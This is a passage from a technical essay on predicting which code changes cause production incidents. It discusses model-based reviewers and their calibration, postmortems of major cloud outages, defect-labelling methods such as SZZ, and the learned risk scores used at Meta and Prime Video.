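Limited evidence suggests that models from different companies often fail on the same tasks. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 each solved about 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. All three failed on 15.6% of the tasks, compared with the roughly 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. This evidence is less direct than a test comparing how often a model misses faults in its own code and in other models' code. Some tasks are also harder than others, so the models didn't necessarily make the same mistakes.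 Even so, a model used as a gate is less useful if it reviews worst the changes that were hardest for the model that wrote them.

Taherkhani and colleagues took questions that GPT-5.4 had answered correctly and altered the test inputs to make them harder for it. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 43%. On the same questions, the accuracy of Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS fell from just under 50% to 24%, although the researchers hadn't used either model to choose the alterations. Again, the drop in these two models could reflect inputs that are harder in general as well as weaknesses the models share.

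All twelve models in Bogomolov and Zharov's study predicted fewer test failures than there were, so a second model added as a reviewer would often also predict a pass.

One option is to use a different model as the reviewer. Models differ in some of their weaknesses, as GPT-5.2 and Gemini did on altered inputs. Ugare and Chandra's 93% also came from a Claude model checking patches written with Gemini, but they didn't test whether Gemini would have done worse on its own patches. The gain can be small. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, a fourth model chose among the three models' patches and reached 78.2%, which was 1.4 points above the best single model, while perfect selection would have gained 7.6 points.

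Another option is to have the reviewer start a new conversation without the author's reasoning. This removes mistakes that began with a wrong assumption earlier in the task, but not those that come from training. When Pereira and colleagues had models criticize and revise their own reviews, detection rose by 3 to 13 percentage points. But some developers interviewed for *Level Up!* said that separate agents or passes sometimes caught the same issues.

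Tools let a reviewer check an assumption. A search for the definition of `format` gives the right answer even if the model assumed something else, but the model has to run the search. In Ugare and Chandra's test, free exploration did not improve Opus 4.5's results. They improved only when the template required evidence for each step.

Running the code is the strongest check on a model's prediction, because the result doesn't depend on a model's judgment. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that judging patches without running them takes fewer resources but can be less reliable, and that style can affect the verdict. But running tests only checks the behavior they cover. *SWE-Proof* (2026) cites audits that found many patches counted as correct on SWE-bench passed only because the tests were weak.

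If a model writes the tests, they can contain its misunderstandings. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) had models write tests for programs whose behaviour had just changed. More than 99% of the tests that failed would have passed on the old version, so they were still checking for the old behaviour. Such tests could expose an accidental change, but they would also flag an intended one.

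For a change that should preserve behaviour, a tool can run the old and new versions on many generated inputs and compare the results, so nobody has to specify the correct outputs. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) did this for code refactored by six models. About 26% of the new versions behaved differently, even though the models were told to avoid unsafe rewriting. A gate therefore shouldn't accept an agent's description of a change as "refactoring only" without checking it.

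A reviewer could test the shop's checkout with a stand-in server that replies after eight seconds, and see the checkout time out. This would confirm the effect, but the reviewer would only think to run the test if they already suspected the timeout.

### Whether confidence matches accuracy

A gate could let a model's confident approvals through and send the rest to people. This works only if the confidence is calibrated, which means that about 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are correct. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error. They group answers with similar scores, find the gap between the average score and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps:

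error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share correct − average score|

A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0.

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained models to read the record of an agent's attempt at a task and answer yes or no to whether it had succeeded. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Two of these models were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, but one had three times the calibration error of the other.

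The mix of training examples also made a large difference. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a successful attempt by the agent Qwen3-Coder-Flash scores higher than a failed one. The other columns give calibration error for that agent and for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

| Successful to failed attempts in training | Ranking, Flash | Error, Flash | Error, Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.805 | 0.080 | 0.121 |
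| 1 to 1 | 0.782 | 0.132 | 0.157 |
| 1 to 8 | 0.778 | 0.349 | 0.541 |

Ranking hardly changed, but the calibration error more than quadrupled. A company that checked only whether good changes tend to score above bad ones would miss that increase. The error was also larger for the stronger agent in every row, so a threshold chosen for one agent may be wrong for its successor.

These scores come from models trained for the purpose. When a general model writes "high confidence" in a review, the phrase doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. Ugare and Chandra's template has a field for confidence, but they scored only the final answers. In one case, the agent carefully traced five functions, missed later code that already handled the problem, and gave a confident wrong answer. Someone needs to compare such statements with the outcomes of the same agent's earlier changes before using them in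 a gate.

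## What production incidents show about predictability

Studying past incidents is one way to find out whether predictions could prevent new ones. After a serious incident, engineers usually write a postmortem, an account of what failed, why, and how they restored service. Researchers have sorted thousands of postmortems by cause. A few large outages are also documented well enough to ask whether anyone could have found the problem before the change landed.

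### Triggers, faults and conditions

O'Reilly's *Example Postmortem*, from a handbook by Google's engineers, describes an imaginary 66-minute outage of a search service for Shakespeare's works. Someone has discovered a new sonnet, and many people search for a word that appears in none of the known works. Every search that finds nothing leaks a little of the server's resources. Normally so few searches fail that nobody notices the leak, but this time the failure spreads until the whole service is down.

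The leak is the underlying fault, the defect that makes a failure possible. The rush of searches is the trigger, the event that starts the failure at a particular moment. How far the failure spreads depends on other conditions, such as how busy the servers already are and where the load goes when one of them stops. Some failures keep themselves going. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) describes faults that spread from one component to another and reproduce themselves, as the shop's retry storm does.

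Suppose the shop's payments service was fast when the timeout change landed in spring, and slowed down only in the December rush. The underlying fault is the five-second timeout, and the trigger is the rush. The retry loop and the payments service's limit of 120 requests a minute are the conditions that turn slow payments into an outage. A reviewer in spring couldn't know which day would be the busiest, but would only need to work out that checkout fails badly whenever payments take longer than five seconds.

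### Deciding what caused an outage

On 12 November 2026, many customers lost access to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The outage lasted from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next day (365Fanatic, *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, 2026) and reached 74 countries (Constantin, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, 2026). In July, Microsoft had installed a Windows fix on the gateway servers that email traffic passes through. The fix ran without trouble for more than three months, but under heavy load it made newer servers with many processor cores freeze (Microsoft's preliminary account, reprinted in Office Watch, *Microsoft 365 outage*, 2026).

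Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that coincided that day: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto the Exchange gateways, and North America was at its daily peak. When some servers froze, the others took over their traffic and froze too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

Microsoft treats the July defect as the cause because the three conditions "would not have caused a disruption without the underlying defect", though the defect hadn't caused one without those conditions either. Blaming the fix is sensible, since the servers were supposed to cope with the conditions. But this relies on a judgement about what the servers should have coped with, which engineers could make only after the incident.

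Such judgements can change. Microsoft first attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated fault the day before, then five days later attributed it to planned maintenance. Anyone who copied the first version into an incident database would now have one contributing factor wrong.

An Azure outage in January 2024 is harder to classify. Microsoft found that a configuration change exposed a defect in a feature from June 2020, as reported by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes (2024). Someone filling in a form has to decide whether to record the cause as "configuration" or "code", and whether to date it to that month or more than three years earlier.

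In *AutoARTS*, Dogga, Bansal and colleagues studied more than 2,000 Azure incidents. They found that labelling by hand is prone to error and concluded that a single root cause can't capture everything that contributed to an incident. For the same reason, *Incidents*, an engineer's review of several hundred incidents, sorts them by "trigger" and avoids the term "root cause", since a trigger may only have brought existing problems to the surface.

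Without a detailed postmortem, people may blame changes for outages with very little evidence. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine outages that made the news in one week of November 2026. Bank executives and the US National Security Agency (NSA) told Congress that work to fix security flaws caused the outages. Hochstein found reports that explicitly mentioned such work for only one of the nine, the NSA's own outage.

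### What collections of incidents show

Google records the trigger and the root cause of each outage separately. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. Microsoft researchers studied the root causes of 152 severe incidents in Microsoft Teams, a chat and meeting service. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Satarin, 2023) summarizes their results.

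| Google: what triggered the outage | Share | Microsoft Teams: root cause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version of a program | 37% | Code bug | 27.0% |
| New configuration | 31% | Failure of a service it depends on | 16.4% |
| Change in users' behaviour | 9% | Infrastructure | 15.8% |
| Data-processing pipeline | 6% | Deployment error | 13.2% |
| Change by a service provider | 5% | Configuration bug | 12.5% |
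| Gradual loss of performance | 5% | Database or network | 10.5% |
| Capacity management | 5% | Authentication failure | 4.6% |
| Hardware | 2% | | |

At Google, new programs and new configuration triggered 68% of the outages. In Teams, bugs in code and configuration account for only about 40% of incidents. The figures are compatible because Google's table counts the events that started outages, while the Teams study counts underlying problems. When Google's engineers classified root causes instead, the largest categories were software (41%), failures in the development process (20%) and complex system behaviour (17%).

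Liu, Lu and colleagues found a similar share in *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019). They looked at severe incidents in Azure over six months of 2018 and traced 112 of them, around 40%, to software bugs. Many of these involved data formats, timing, or the way the software handled faults in other components.

The Teams study describes the other 60% of its incidents as unrelated to code, but some of them involved changes. Deployment errors happen while people are making changes, and together with code and configuration bugs they account for 53% of the incidents. Not all of that 53% came from recent changes. The best evidence of recency is that engineers stopped 47% of the configuration-bug incidents by rolling back, which suggests that the bad configuration was new.

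Otherwise, how an incident was resolved is a poor guide to its cause. Engineers resolved only 21% of the Teams incidents by fixing code or configuration, because they often had faster options, such as adding machines. *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps* describes the other 79% as a share of the incidents caused by code or configuration bugs, but the Teams study's figures show that it is a share of all incidents.

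Google's 68% is the share of outages that began with a change, not the risk that a change will cause an outage. A gate has to be based on that risk, which at Meta is roughly two in a thousand changes. Meta's figure would be the same even if changes had triggered all of its incidents. A release can also combine many people's changes, so knowing that the release triggered an outage doesn't identify the faulty change.

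#### When every system is correct on its own

Some incidents happen even though no component is faulty. In *Fail through the Cracks*, Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) read 55 public incident reports from Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud services. In 11 of them (20%), two systems interacted badly although each followed its own specification. These incidents lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight of them also damaged other services.

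In one production incident, Google's system for user identities ran short of resources. A monitor that was no longer registered reported the system's usage as 0. The quota system treated this as zero expected load and cut the identity system's allowance. YouTube and Gmail were among the services affected. A reviewer could have read all the code of either the monitor or the quota system and found nothing wrong, because zero is a valid usage value.

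Public reports rarely include the code, so Tang and colleagues also studied 120 such failures in open-source systems. Of these, 51% involved data that one system passed to another, and 32% involved configuration or monitoring. For example, the file system HDFS gives compressed files a size of −1, but Spark, a data-processing system, stops with an error if a file's size is negative.

Another case is much like the shop's retry storm. Flink, which processes streams of data, requests containers to run its work from the resource manager YARN, and repeats the request every 500 milliseconds until it gets them. When YARN took longer than that, Flink requested all the outstanding containers again, plus more, until it had made thousands of requests and overloaded YARN. The 500-millisecond interval was in Flink's code, but the time YARN took depended on how many containers Flink requested.

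Better dependency graphs would help with some of these failures, but they would have to cover several systems, and companies struggle to keep such graphs complete. *Towards intelligent incident management*, based on two years of practice at Microsoft, lists incomplete dependencies between services and resources as one of two critical challenges.

#### Which incidents get counted

All these collections are selective. The Teams study includes only severe incidents and left out about 35% of the incidents because their postmortems were incomplete. Tang and colleagues point out that cloud companies typically publish reports only on their worst outages. According to Hochstein, Microsoft's preliminary report on the November outage was apparently open only to customers until someone posted it on Reddit.

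Published incident reports often omit the cause. In a bachelor's thesis, *Linking Software Changes to Incident Reports*, Bunschoten (2025) collected 979 public incident reports from Google and found a stated root cause in only 258, of which 56 were too vague to classify. Overload was the most common cause, ahead of code defects (53) and configuration errors (44). Bunschoten labelled 50 reports by hand and used an automatic classifier for the rest, so these counts are approximate.

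Incident records also leave out the faulty changes that tests and reviewers stopped. If a company's tests catch nearly every fault in its code, most of its incidents will come from hardware, overload and other companies' services. A low share of incidents caused by code bugs may therefore mean that checks before landing work well, rather than that they are of little use.

### Could anyone have found it before landing?

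For the Microsoft outage and four other large ones, we can compare what people knew when the change landed with what they learned from the failure.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a new file of detection rules that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In February it had released software that defined a type of rule with 21 inputs, but the code that ran such rules supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the last input, so the software never had to read it. A rule in the July file checked that input, so the software tried to read a value that wasn't there. The failure was predictable because both numbers were in the code in February and a program could have compared them. CrowdStrike has since added that check to its build.

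Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 also began with unused code. On 29 May, Google had added a feature to Service Control, which checks whether each request to its cloud is within the customer's limits. The new code crashed if a policy had blank fields, but no policy triggered the code during the rollout. Two weeks later, a policy with blank fields entered the database and spread around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in region after region. This failure too was predictable, at least as a risk, because a reviewer or a static analysis tool can notice that code uses a field without checking whether it is empty.

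Cloudflare had an outage on 18 November 2025 after it changed the permissions in a database. The change gave a query access to a second set of tables. The query didn't specify which set to use, so it began to return duplicate rows. Another program turned these rows into a file for detecting bots. The file exceeded a limit of 200 entries in the software that handles customers' traffic, and that software crashed. A dependency graph of the code probably wouldn't connect a database permission to that limit. An agent could trace the connection by reading the query and both programs, but it would need a reason to look. A test of the whole sequence with the new permissions would have exposed the problem.

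Amazon's outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 started with a timing fault in existing software, not a new change. DynamoDB, a database service that much of Amazon's cloud relies on, runs several copies of a program that keeps its network addresses up to date. One copy fell far behind and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left no addresses. Each step made sense by itself. Some tools check every possible order of steps in a simplified model of a program, but someone has to write the model and include such a long delay in it.

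Microsoft tested its July fix on machines with fewer cores and different traffic from the live servers. A dependency graph couldn't have exposed the problem, because it doesn't represent core counts or load. A test on a many-core server under realistic load might have exposed it. The tester wouldn't have had to foresee November's combination of maintenance, Teams traffic and peak demand, because these mattered only by increasing the load on each server.

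| Outage | What changed | Was the dependency visible in the code? | What the tests lacked | Time from change to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Code in February, a rule file in July | Yes, as 21 inputs defined and 20 supplied | A rule that used the last input | Almost five months for the code, almost none for the file |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Code in May, a policy in June | Yes, as a field used without a check | A policy with blank fields | Two weeks for the code, almost none for the policy |
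| Amazon DynamoDB, October 2025 | Nothing that set it off | Only by working through the order of steps | One copy running far behind another | Unknown |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Database permissions | Only across a query, a generated file and two programs | The query's results with the new permissions | Less than half an hour |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | A Windows fix in July | No, because it involved hardware and load | Many-core servers with realistic traffic | More than three months |

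So a fairly ordinary check of the code could have found two of the five faults. Five famous outages are too small and unusual a sample for estimating how many incidents are predictable.

In both cases, the last change before the failure was to data rather than code. A gate that examined only code could have caught the problem in February or May, but it would have ignored the later changes to the rule file and the policy. Configuration needs the same attention. *RESOLVED* (2025), a Boston University notice to staff and students, reports Microsoft's finding that an inadvertent configuration change triggered the Azure Front Door outage of 29 October 2025.

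Code can also fail by producing bad configuration. In July 2022, Microsoft deployed a new version of the service that supplies settings to its other products. According to IT World Canada, a defect made the new version incompatible with the services that used it, so it sent them incorrect settings. Testing the existing services against the new version would be a natural way to look for this kind of fault before merging the change.

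### Faults that stay hidden

A faulty code change can do its damage later, or do it at once without anyone noticing. Microsoft's July fix did no damage until the load rose, so even perfect monitoring in August would have found nothing wrong. In another case, a code change on 17 February 2025 stopped some records of user logins from reaching Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps, a security product. Office365ITPros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) reports that Microsoft deployed the repair on 30 November, 286 days later. Until then, alerts and searches that used those records were incomplete. Better monitoring could have caught this fault sooner, because the number of arriving records had dropped.

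In the Teams study, 70% of the incidents that had no monitor to detect them came from code bugs, and code bugs took significantly longer to detect than most other causes. The researchers therefore recommend better testing of code changes instead of relying on monitoring.

A delay also makes it harder to limit the damage. Staged rollout catches only problems that occur while the company is watching, and that period had ended months earlier for the July fix. According to Office Watch, the change was also too old for Microsoft's usual tools to undo. Engineers had to roll out a new fix that returned the code to its earlier state.

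For anyone measuring predictions, the main problem is when to count a change as safe. Suppose a company does so after 30 days without an incident. Let p be the share of changes that will ever cause an incident, and F the share of those whose incident comes within 30 days. Then the share of "safe" changes that will still cause one is

p(1 − F) / (1 − pF)

If 200 of 100,000 changes cause an incident, but only 160 do so within 30 days, a 30-day cutoff leaves the other 40 counted as safe. Those 40 are only 0.04% of the 99,840 changes counted as safe, but a fifth of all the harmful changes.

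Suppose a tool flags 2,000 of the 100,000 changes, including 80 of the 160 that fail early but only 4 of the 40 that fail late. It is likely to catch a smaller share of the late failures because they depend on conditions that neither the tests nor the first month of use produced.

| | Counted after 30 days | Counted after every incident |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | 160 | 200 |
| Harmful changes flagged | 80 | 84 |
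| Recall | 50% | 42% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 4.2% |

The early count overstates recall and includes four correct warnings among the false alarms. If the company used this count to improve the tool, it would teach the tool to ignore those four warnings.

Little is known about the real value of F. In Bunschoten's thesis, 43 of the 53 incidents from code defects (81%) and 33 of the 44 from configuration errors (75%) came soon after whatever caused them. This suggests that most failures are early. But the labels depend on phrases such as "due to a recent change" rather than dates, so we can't tell from them how many incidents came within 30 days of their cause. Recent changes are also easier to blame, which may make early failures more likely to have a stated cause.

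Waiting longer before counting a change as safe helps, but no fixed period is long enough for every fault. Microsoft's fix was at least 104 days old when it failed, so a company that waited 90 days would also have counted it as safe. The defect behind the January 2024 Azure outage was more than three years old, and a company that waited that long would be measuring its tool on code and coding agents it had already replaced.

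It is more accurate to record how long each change has gone without an incident. Medical researchers do this with patients who leave a trial early, recording them as being well only up to their last visit. The same methods can estimate how many incidents are still to come, as long as engineers eventually trace each incident to the right change. If Microsoft had blamed its outage on the maintenance alone, the July fix would still have been classified as safe, and the harmless maintenance would have been classified as harmful.

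### Does hindsight make every outage look predictable?

The verdicts on the five outages are open to hindsight bias because they were made after the failures. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of past events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more likely than the others did, and were mostly unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. Anyone who has read about CrowdStrike's outage can find the mismatch between 21 and 20 in seconds, but in February 2024 it was one detail in a large release, and nobody had a reason to count.

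Postmortems make the bias worse. Their writers know what failed, so they select the facts that led to the failure and leave out the many others that looked just as worrying but proved harmless. Microsoft's lab probably differed from its live servers in many ways besides the number of cores. If there were 30 differences and a failure required two of them together, the testers would have had 435 pairs to try.

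So the number of harmless changes a check would have stopped matters as much as whether it would have caught a past outage. A check that held any change reaching every server at once would have stopped CrowdStrike's rule file, along with every other rule file the company sent out that way. The check CrowdStrike added is much better in this respect, because it gives a warning only when the two numbers differ, which should never happen.

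The fairest test is to give a tool past changes as they stood when they landed, with the harmful ones mixed among many harmless ones and without the postmortems. If a language model was trained after July 2024, its training data probably includes reports of CrowdStrike's outage, so it might recognise the change instead of analysing it. To test language models, researchers would have to use private incidents or ones that happened after the model's training ended.

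After studying past failures between systems, Tang and colleagues built a tool that tests how Spark and Hive, a data warehouse system, exchange data. It found 15 new discrepancies, nine of which developers have acknowledged. Past incidents had shown the researchers what kind of problem to look for, but not where these ones were. The result is some evidence, not based on hindsight, that faults can be found in advance. It is weaker evidence that harm can be predicted, because the researchers didn't establish how many of the 15 would ever have caused an incident.

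A company can collect stronger evidence from its own changes. When a change lands, the company would store every prediction about it and the conditions under which the change is expected to fail, and would not edit the record afterward. A warning that "checkout will charge customers twice if payments take longer than five seconds" could then count as correct even if payments first became that slow nine months later.

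## Risk scores learned from past incidents

Developers can use a dependency graph, or a model that reads the code, to work out what a change will affect. A risk score is instead based on how often similar changes caused trouble in the past. Car insurers likewise estimate risk from similar drivers' accident records, though they can't predict where a particular driver will crash.

A risk score for the shop's timeout change might reflect that the change edits one line of one file, that many people have worked on that file, and that earlier edits to it led to incidents. It wouldn't take checkout or its slow replies into account. If 1% of past changes with those features caused an incident, the estimated risk is 1%. The method works even where the dependency graph is missing an arrow, as long as engineers traced past incidents to the changes that caused them.

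Some companies write the scoring rules by hand. *Learning from Change* (2026) describes a regulated company whose software gives each planned change a score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as high risk. The score is only as accurate as the details people type into the change's ticket. A learned score takes its weights from the outcomes of past changes rather than from hand-written rules.

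### Just-in-time defect prediction

Audris Mockus and David Weiss published an early model of this kind in 2000. It estimated the chance that a piece of work on 5ESS, a telephone switching system, would introduce a defect. They used measures such as the number of files and subsystems involved and the number of lines added, and found that changes by experienced programmers were less likely to be faulty.

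Mockus also worked on a much larger study. Kamei, Shihab and colleagues (2013), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, used more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects. "Just-in-time" means that the prediction arrives when a programmer submits a change and still remembers the details. Most earlier models ranked whole files or packages, often long after the edits. The study used 14 measures in five groups:

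| Group | Measures | The timeout change |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Subsystems, directories and files touched, and how evenly the edits are spread over the files | One file |
| Size | Lines added, lines deleted, length of the files beforehand | One line replaced |
| Purpose | Whether the change fixes a defect | No |
| History | How many people edited the files before, how long ago, and in how many separate changes | Probably many people, since the client is shared |
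| Experience | The author's earlier changes in total, recently and in this subsystem | Unclear for a coding agent |

Kamei and colleagues measured evenness with entropy. If pₖ is the share of the edited lines that fall in file k, and n is the number of files, then

evenness = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ / log₂ n

A change that edits 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files has an evenness of 0.92, and one that edits 58, 1 and 1 has an evenness of 0.15. A programmer who makes an evenly spread change has to keep track of more places.

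The model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each measure by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

The model flagged changes that scored above 0.5. On average, it found 64% of the changes that introduced defects, with a precision of 34%. The open-source projects had 9.4 changes a day, of which 1.9 introduced a defect. The model flagged 3.4 of the 9.4 changes, and 1.3 of those flagged introduced a defect. Precision was very low for one commercial project, a telephone switching system in which about 2.5% of the changes were faulty.

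Ranking changes by this score was a poor way to use reviewers' time. If reviewers could read only 20% of all changed lines and started with the highest-scoring changes, they would find 5% of the faulty changes in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones, compared with 20% if they read in random order. This is probably because large changes get the highest scores and use up the time. A second model, which predicted risk per changed line, raised the shares to 28% and 43%.

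### Labels guessed from later fixes

To train such a model, researchers need to know which past changes introduced defects, and few projects record that. Most researchers therefore guess with SZZ, a method that Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005:

1. Find changes that fix a defect, by looking for words such as "bug" or "fixed" and for bug numbers in their descriptions.
2. Check those numbers against the project's list of bug reports.
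3. For each line that the fix altered, find the last earlier change to that line and label it as the one that introduced the defect.

Whether SZZ identifies the timeout change as the cause depends on how somebody repairs the damage. If they restore the 30-second timeout, SZZ correctly traces the fault to the agent's change. If they edit checkout's call to the client so that it waits longer, SZZ traces the fault to the previous change to that call. If they set `CLIENT_TIMEOUT` on the live machines, SZZ has no code fix to trace, and the agent's change counts as harmless.

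Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues checked SZZ on 38 Apache projects, partly by hand, in *Issues with SZZ* (2019). Only about half of the changes that SZZ identified as bug fixes were real fixes, partly because people often file requests for improvements as bugs. SZZ also missed about a fifth of the real fixes. The basic method also labels edits to comments, blank lines and layout as causes of bugs. Later versions correct for this, but *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (2026) still describes labelling errors as inevitable.

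Wrong labels may do less harm in training than in testing. Herbold and colleagues found that errors in the training data had no significant effect on their models, but errors in the test data could change the measured results considerably. In their example, 25 of 100 files are defective but 50 are labeled defective, so a useless model that calls every file defective would seem to have a precision of 50% instead of 25%. But *SZZ in the time of Pull Requests* (2022) cites a study in which errors from one version of SZZ in the training data significantly reduced the accuracy of predictions, while errors from two other versions did not.

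SZZ and the measures that Kamei and colleagues used remain common, according to *KG-Commit* (2026). Even perfect SZZ labels would only identify defects, most of which never cause an incident. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* that changes labelled as bugs make up more than 75% of all changes in some projects. Kamei and colleagues also gave every defect the same weight, however much damage it did.

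### Meta's Diff Risk Score

Meta has better labels because its engineers review every incident and identify what triggered it, instead of guessing the trigger from a later repair. Choosing a single trigger still takes judgement, as with Microsoft's July fix.

Meta first used risk models to relax its code freezes, periods such as the winter holidays when engineers couldn't land ordinary changes. For earlier freezes, experts had listed the most sensitive parts of the codebase, and the company limited changes there. Mockus and colleagues used past data to compare this list with two logistic regressions. Each method held back 27.3% of diffs. The experts' list caught 38% of the incidents, the model that scored files caught 56%, and the model that scored whole diffs caught 60.8%.

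Meta used the diff model for its winter freeze in 2023 and held back only 16% of diffs. Compared with the year before, 42% more diffs landed and incidents fell by 52%. That is encouraging, but without a control group we can't tell how much of the drop came from the model rather than other improvements.

#### How a language model produces the score

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* tested whether language models could do better than the logistic regression then in use. The team behind that regression had chosen about a dozen measures from nearly 100 candidates, preferring ones that engineers could understand and act on:

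- the size of the edit relative to the file, and whether the diff creates new files
- the number of files, and of people who have edited them
- earlier incidents involving the same file or folder, and whether the file belongs to a critical service
- the complexity and programming language of the files
- whether the author created the file, and how many diffs they have landed

None of these describes what the new code does. A diff that only adds a comment could get a high score because someone else's edit to the same file once caused an incident.

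A language model can read the change itself. The researchers gave it the diff's title, the changed code and the test plan, which lists the commands that the author ran to check the change. Their best model was iDiffLlama-13B, a version of the open model Code Llama with further training on Meta's own code and past diffs. They then fine-tuned it to predict incidents:

1. Take a past diff and add a 1 at the end if it caused an incident, or a 0 if it didn't.
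2. Train the model to predict that last digit from the rest.
3. For a new diff, leave out the digit and use the probability that the model gives to 1 as the risk score.

The researchers decided against prompting a model to write a risk score, because the model might use the scale differently from one diff to the next.

The researchers split the data by date. The training set had 855,282 diffs from January 2022 to early May 2023, of which 1,981 had caused incidents. The test set had 181,052 diffs from July to early October 2023, with 305 incidents. A random split would have let the models learn from changes made after the ones they were tested on, which is impossible in live use. Because incidents are rare, the researchers resampled the training data to include one harmful diff for every five harmless ones, but left the test data unchanged.

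This table shows the share of incidents that each model caught when it held the riskiest 5%, 10% or 50% of diffs:

| Model | 5% held | 10% held | 50% held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| StarBERT, a smaller language model, fine-tuned | 11.5% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, before fine-tuning on incidents | 10.8% | 18.0% | 69.2% |
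| iCodeLlama-34B, after | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, before fine-tuning on incidents | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, after | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

Before fine-tuning, both of the larger models did worse than a dozen simple measures when a small classifier was given their internal representations of each diff. General knowledge of code was therefore not enough, and the models had to learn which changes cause incidents at Meta. Training on past diffs also helped, since iDiffLlama beat a model more than twice its size that was trained only on code. iDiffLlama's advantage over logistic regression was largest when Meta held few diffs. When it held 50%, the two differed by only about a dozen incidents.

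The researchers also tested iDiffLlama on another part of Meta, with separate code and 160 incidents. At the three levels, it caught 21.9%, 39.4% and 88.8% of the incidents, while that organisation's own logistic regression caught 11.9%, 26.3% and 84.4%. So what the model had learned carried over to unfamiliar code, although both organisations share Meta's tools and habits.

The current score may be better. In May 2026, Adams and colleagues wrote that it can catch 60% of incident-causing changes by flagging 10% of diffs. They gave this as an example of what the score is optimized for and did not report a test set or dates. Two months later, Liu and colleagues, also at Meta, still quoted the older result of just over 40%. The 60% figure is plausible for a newer model, but the 2024 figures are much better supported.

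All these percentages count only incidents that Meta traced to a code change. In August 2025, Meta wrote that code changes were the largest cause of its incidents and that configuration changes were another large cause. It has started to build separate models for configuration changes and describes these models as less mature.

### Prime Video's score

Amazon's Prime Video has a similar problem. It freezes releases during live sport, although it estimates that only about 5% of changes cause incidents. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh and colleagues, 2026) presents a risk score that ignores the author and the file's history, partly for privacy and partly so that it works on new projects.

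The researchers used 28 features of three kinds. Volume features count things like added and deleted lines. Structural features describe properties of the code, such as how many separate paths run through it and how deeply its conditions are nested. The rest record the type of change and breaches of coding style. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did most of the measuring, because the researchers had found it hard to maintain separate scripts for three programming languages. Ordinary machine-learning models then turned the features into a score.

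The researchers tested the method on Prime Video's own commits and on ApacheJIT, a public collection from 14 Apache projects:

| Model | Prime Video: precision | Prime Video: recall | ApacheJIT: precision | ApacheJIT: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 93% | 79% | 69% | 88% |
| Random forest (also decision trees) | 81% | 83% | 60% | 98% |
| Logistic regression | 12% | 20% | 12% | 22% |
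| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted with six examples | 16% | 78% | 13% | 87% |

XGBoost averaged a recall of 0.83 and an F-score of 0.81 across the two collections. The prompted model caught most of the risky changes but raised far too many false alarms, which fits Meta's finding that language models need training on past incidents.

The volume features were weak predictors. On Prime Video's data, XGBoost had an F-score of 0.57 with only the volume features and 0.81 with only the structural ones. Dropping the volume features made no real difference.

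#### Is it better than Meta's?

The test data contained one risky commit for every 19 safe ones, so harmful changes were about 30 times as common as in Meta's test. Precision depends heavily on how common they are. The published figures imply that XGBoost wrongly flagged about 0.33% of Prime Video's safe commits. With the same error rates and Meta's share of harmful changes, its precision would fall from 93% to about 29%, and the precision on ApacheJIT would fall from 69% to about 7%.

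Even then, the Prime Video model looks much stronger than Meta's. It caught 79% of the risky commits by flagging about 4% of all commits, while Meta's best model in 2024 caught 26% by holding 5%. The real gap may be smaller, for several reasons.

Kurup and colleagues split their data at random instead of by date, so the models could learn from commits made after the ones they were tested on, including later edits to the same files. Many of the structural features describe the edited file, and a file's exact length and number of functions can be enough to identify it. The models may therefore have partly recognised files that had caused trouble before. This could also explain why structure seemed so much more useful than volume, and why decision trees, which are good at picking out such combinations, did so much better than logistic regression.

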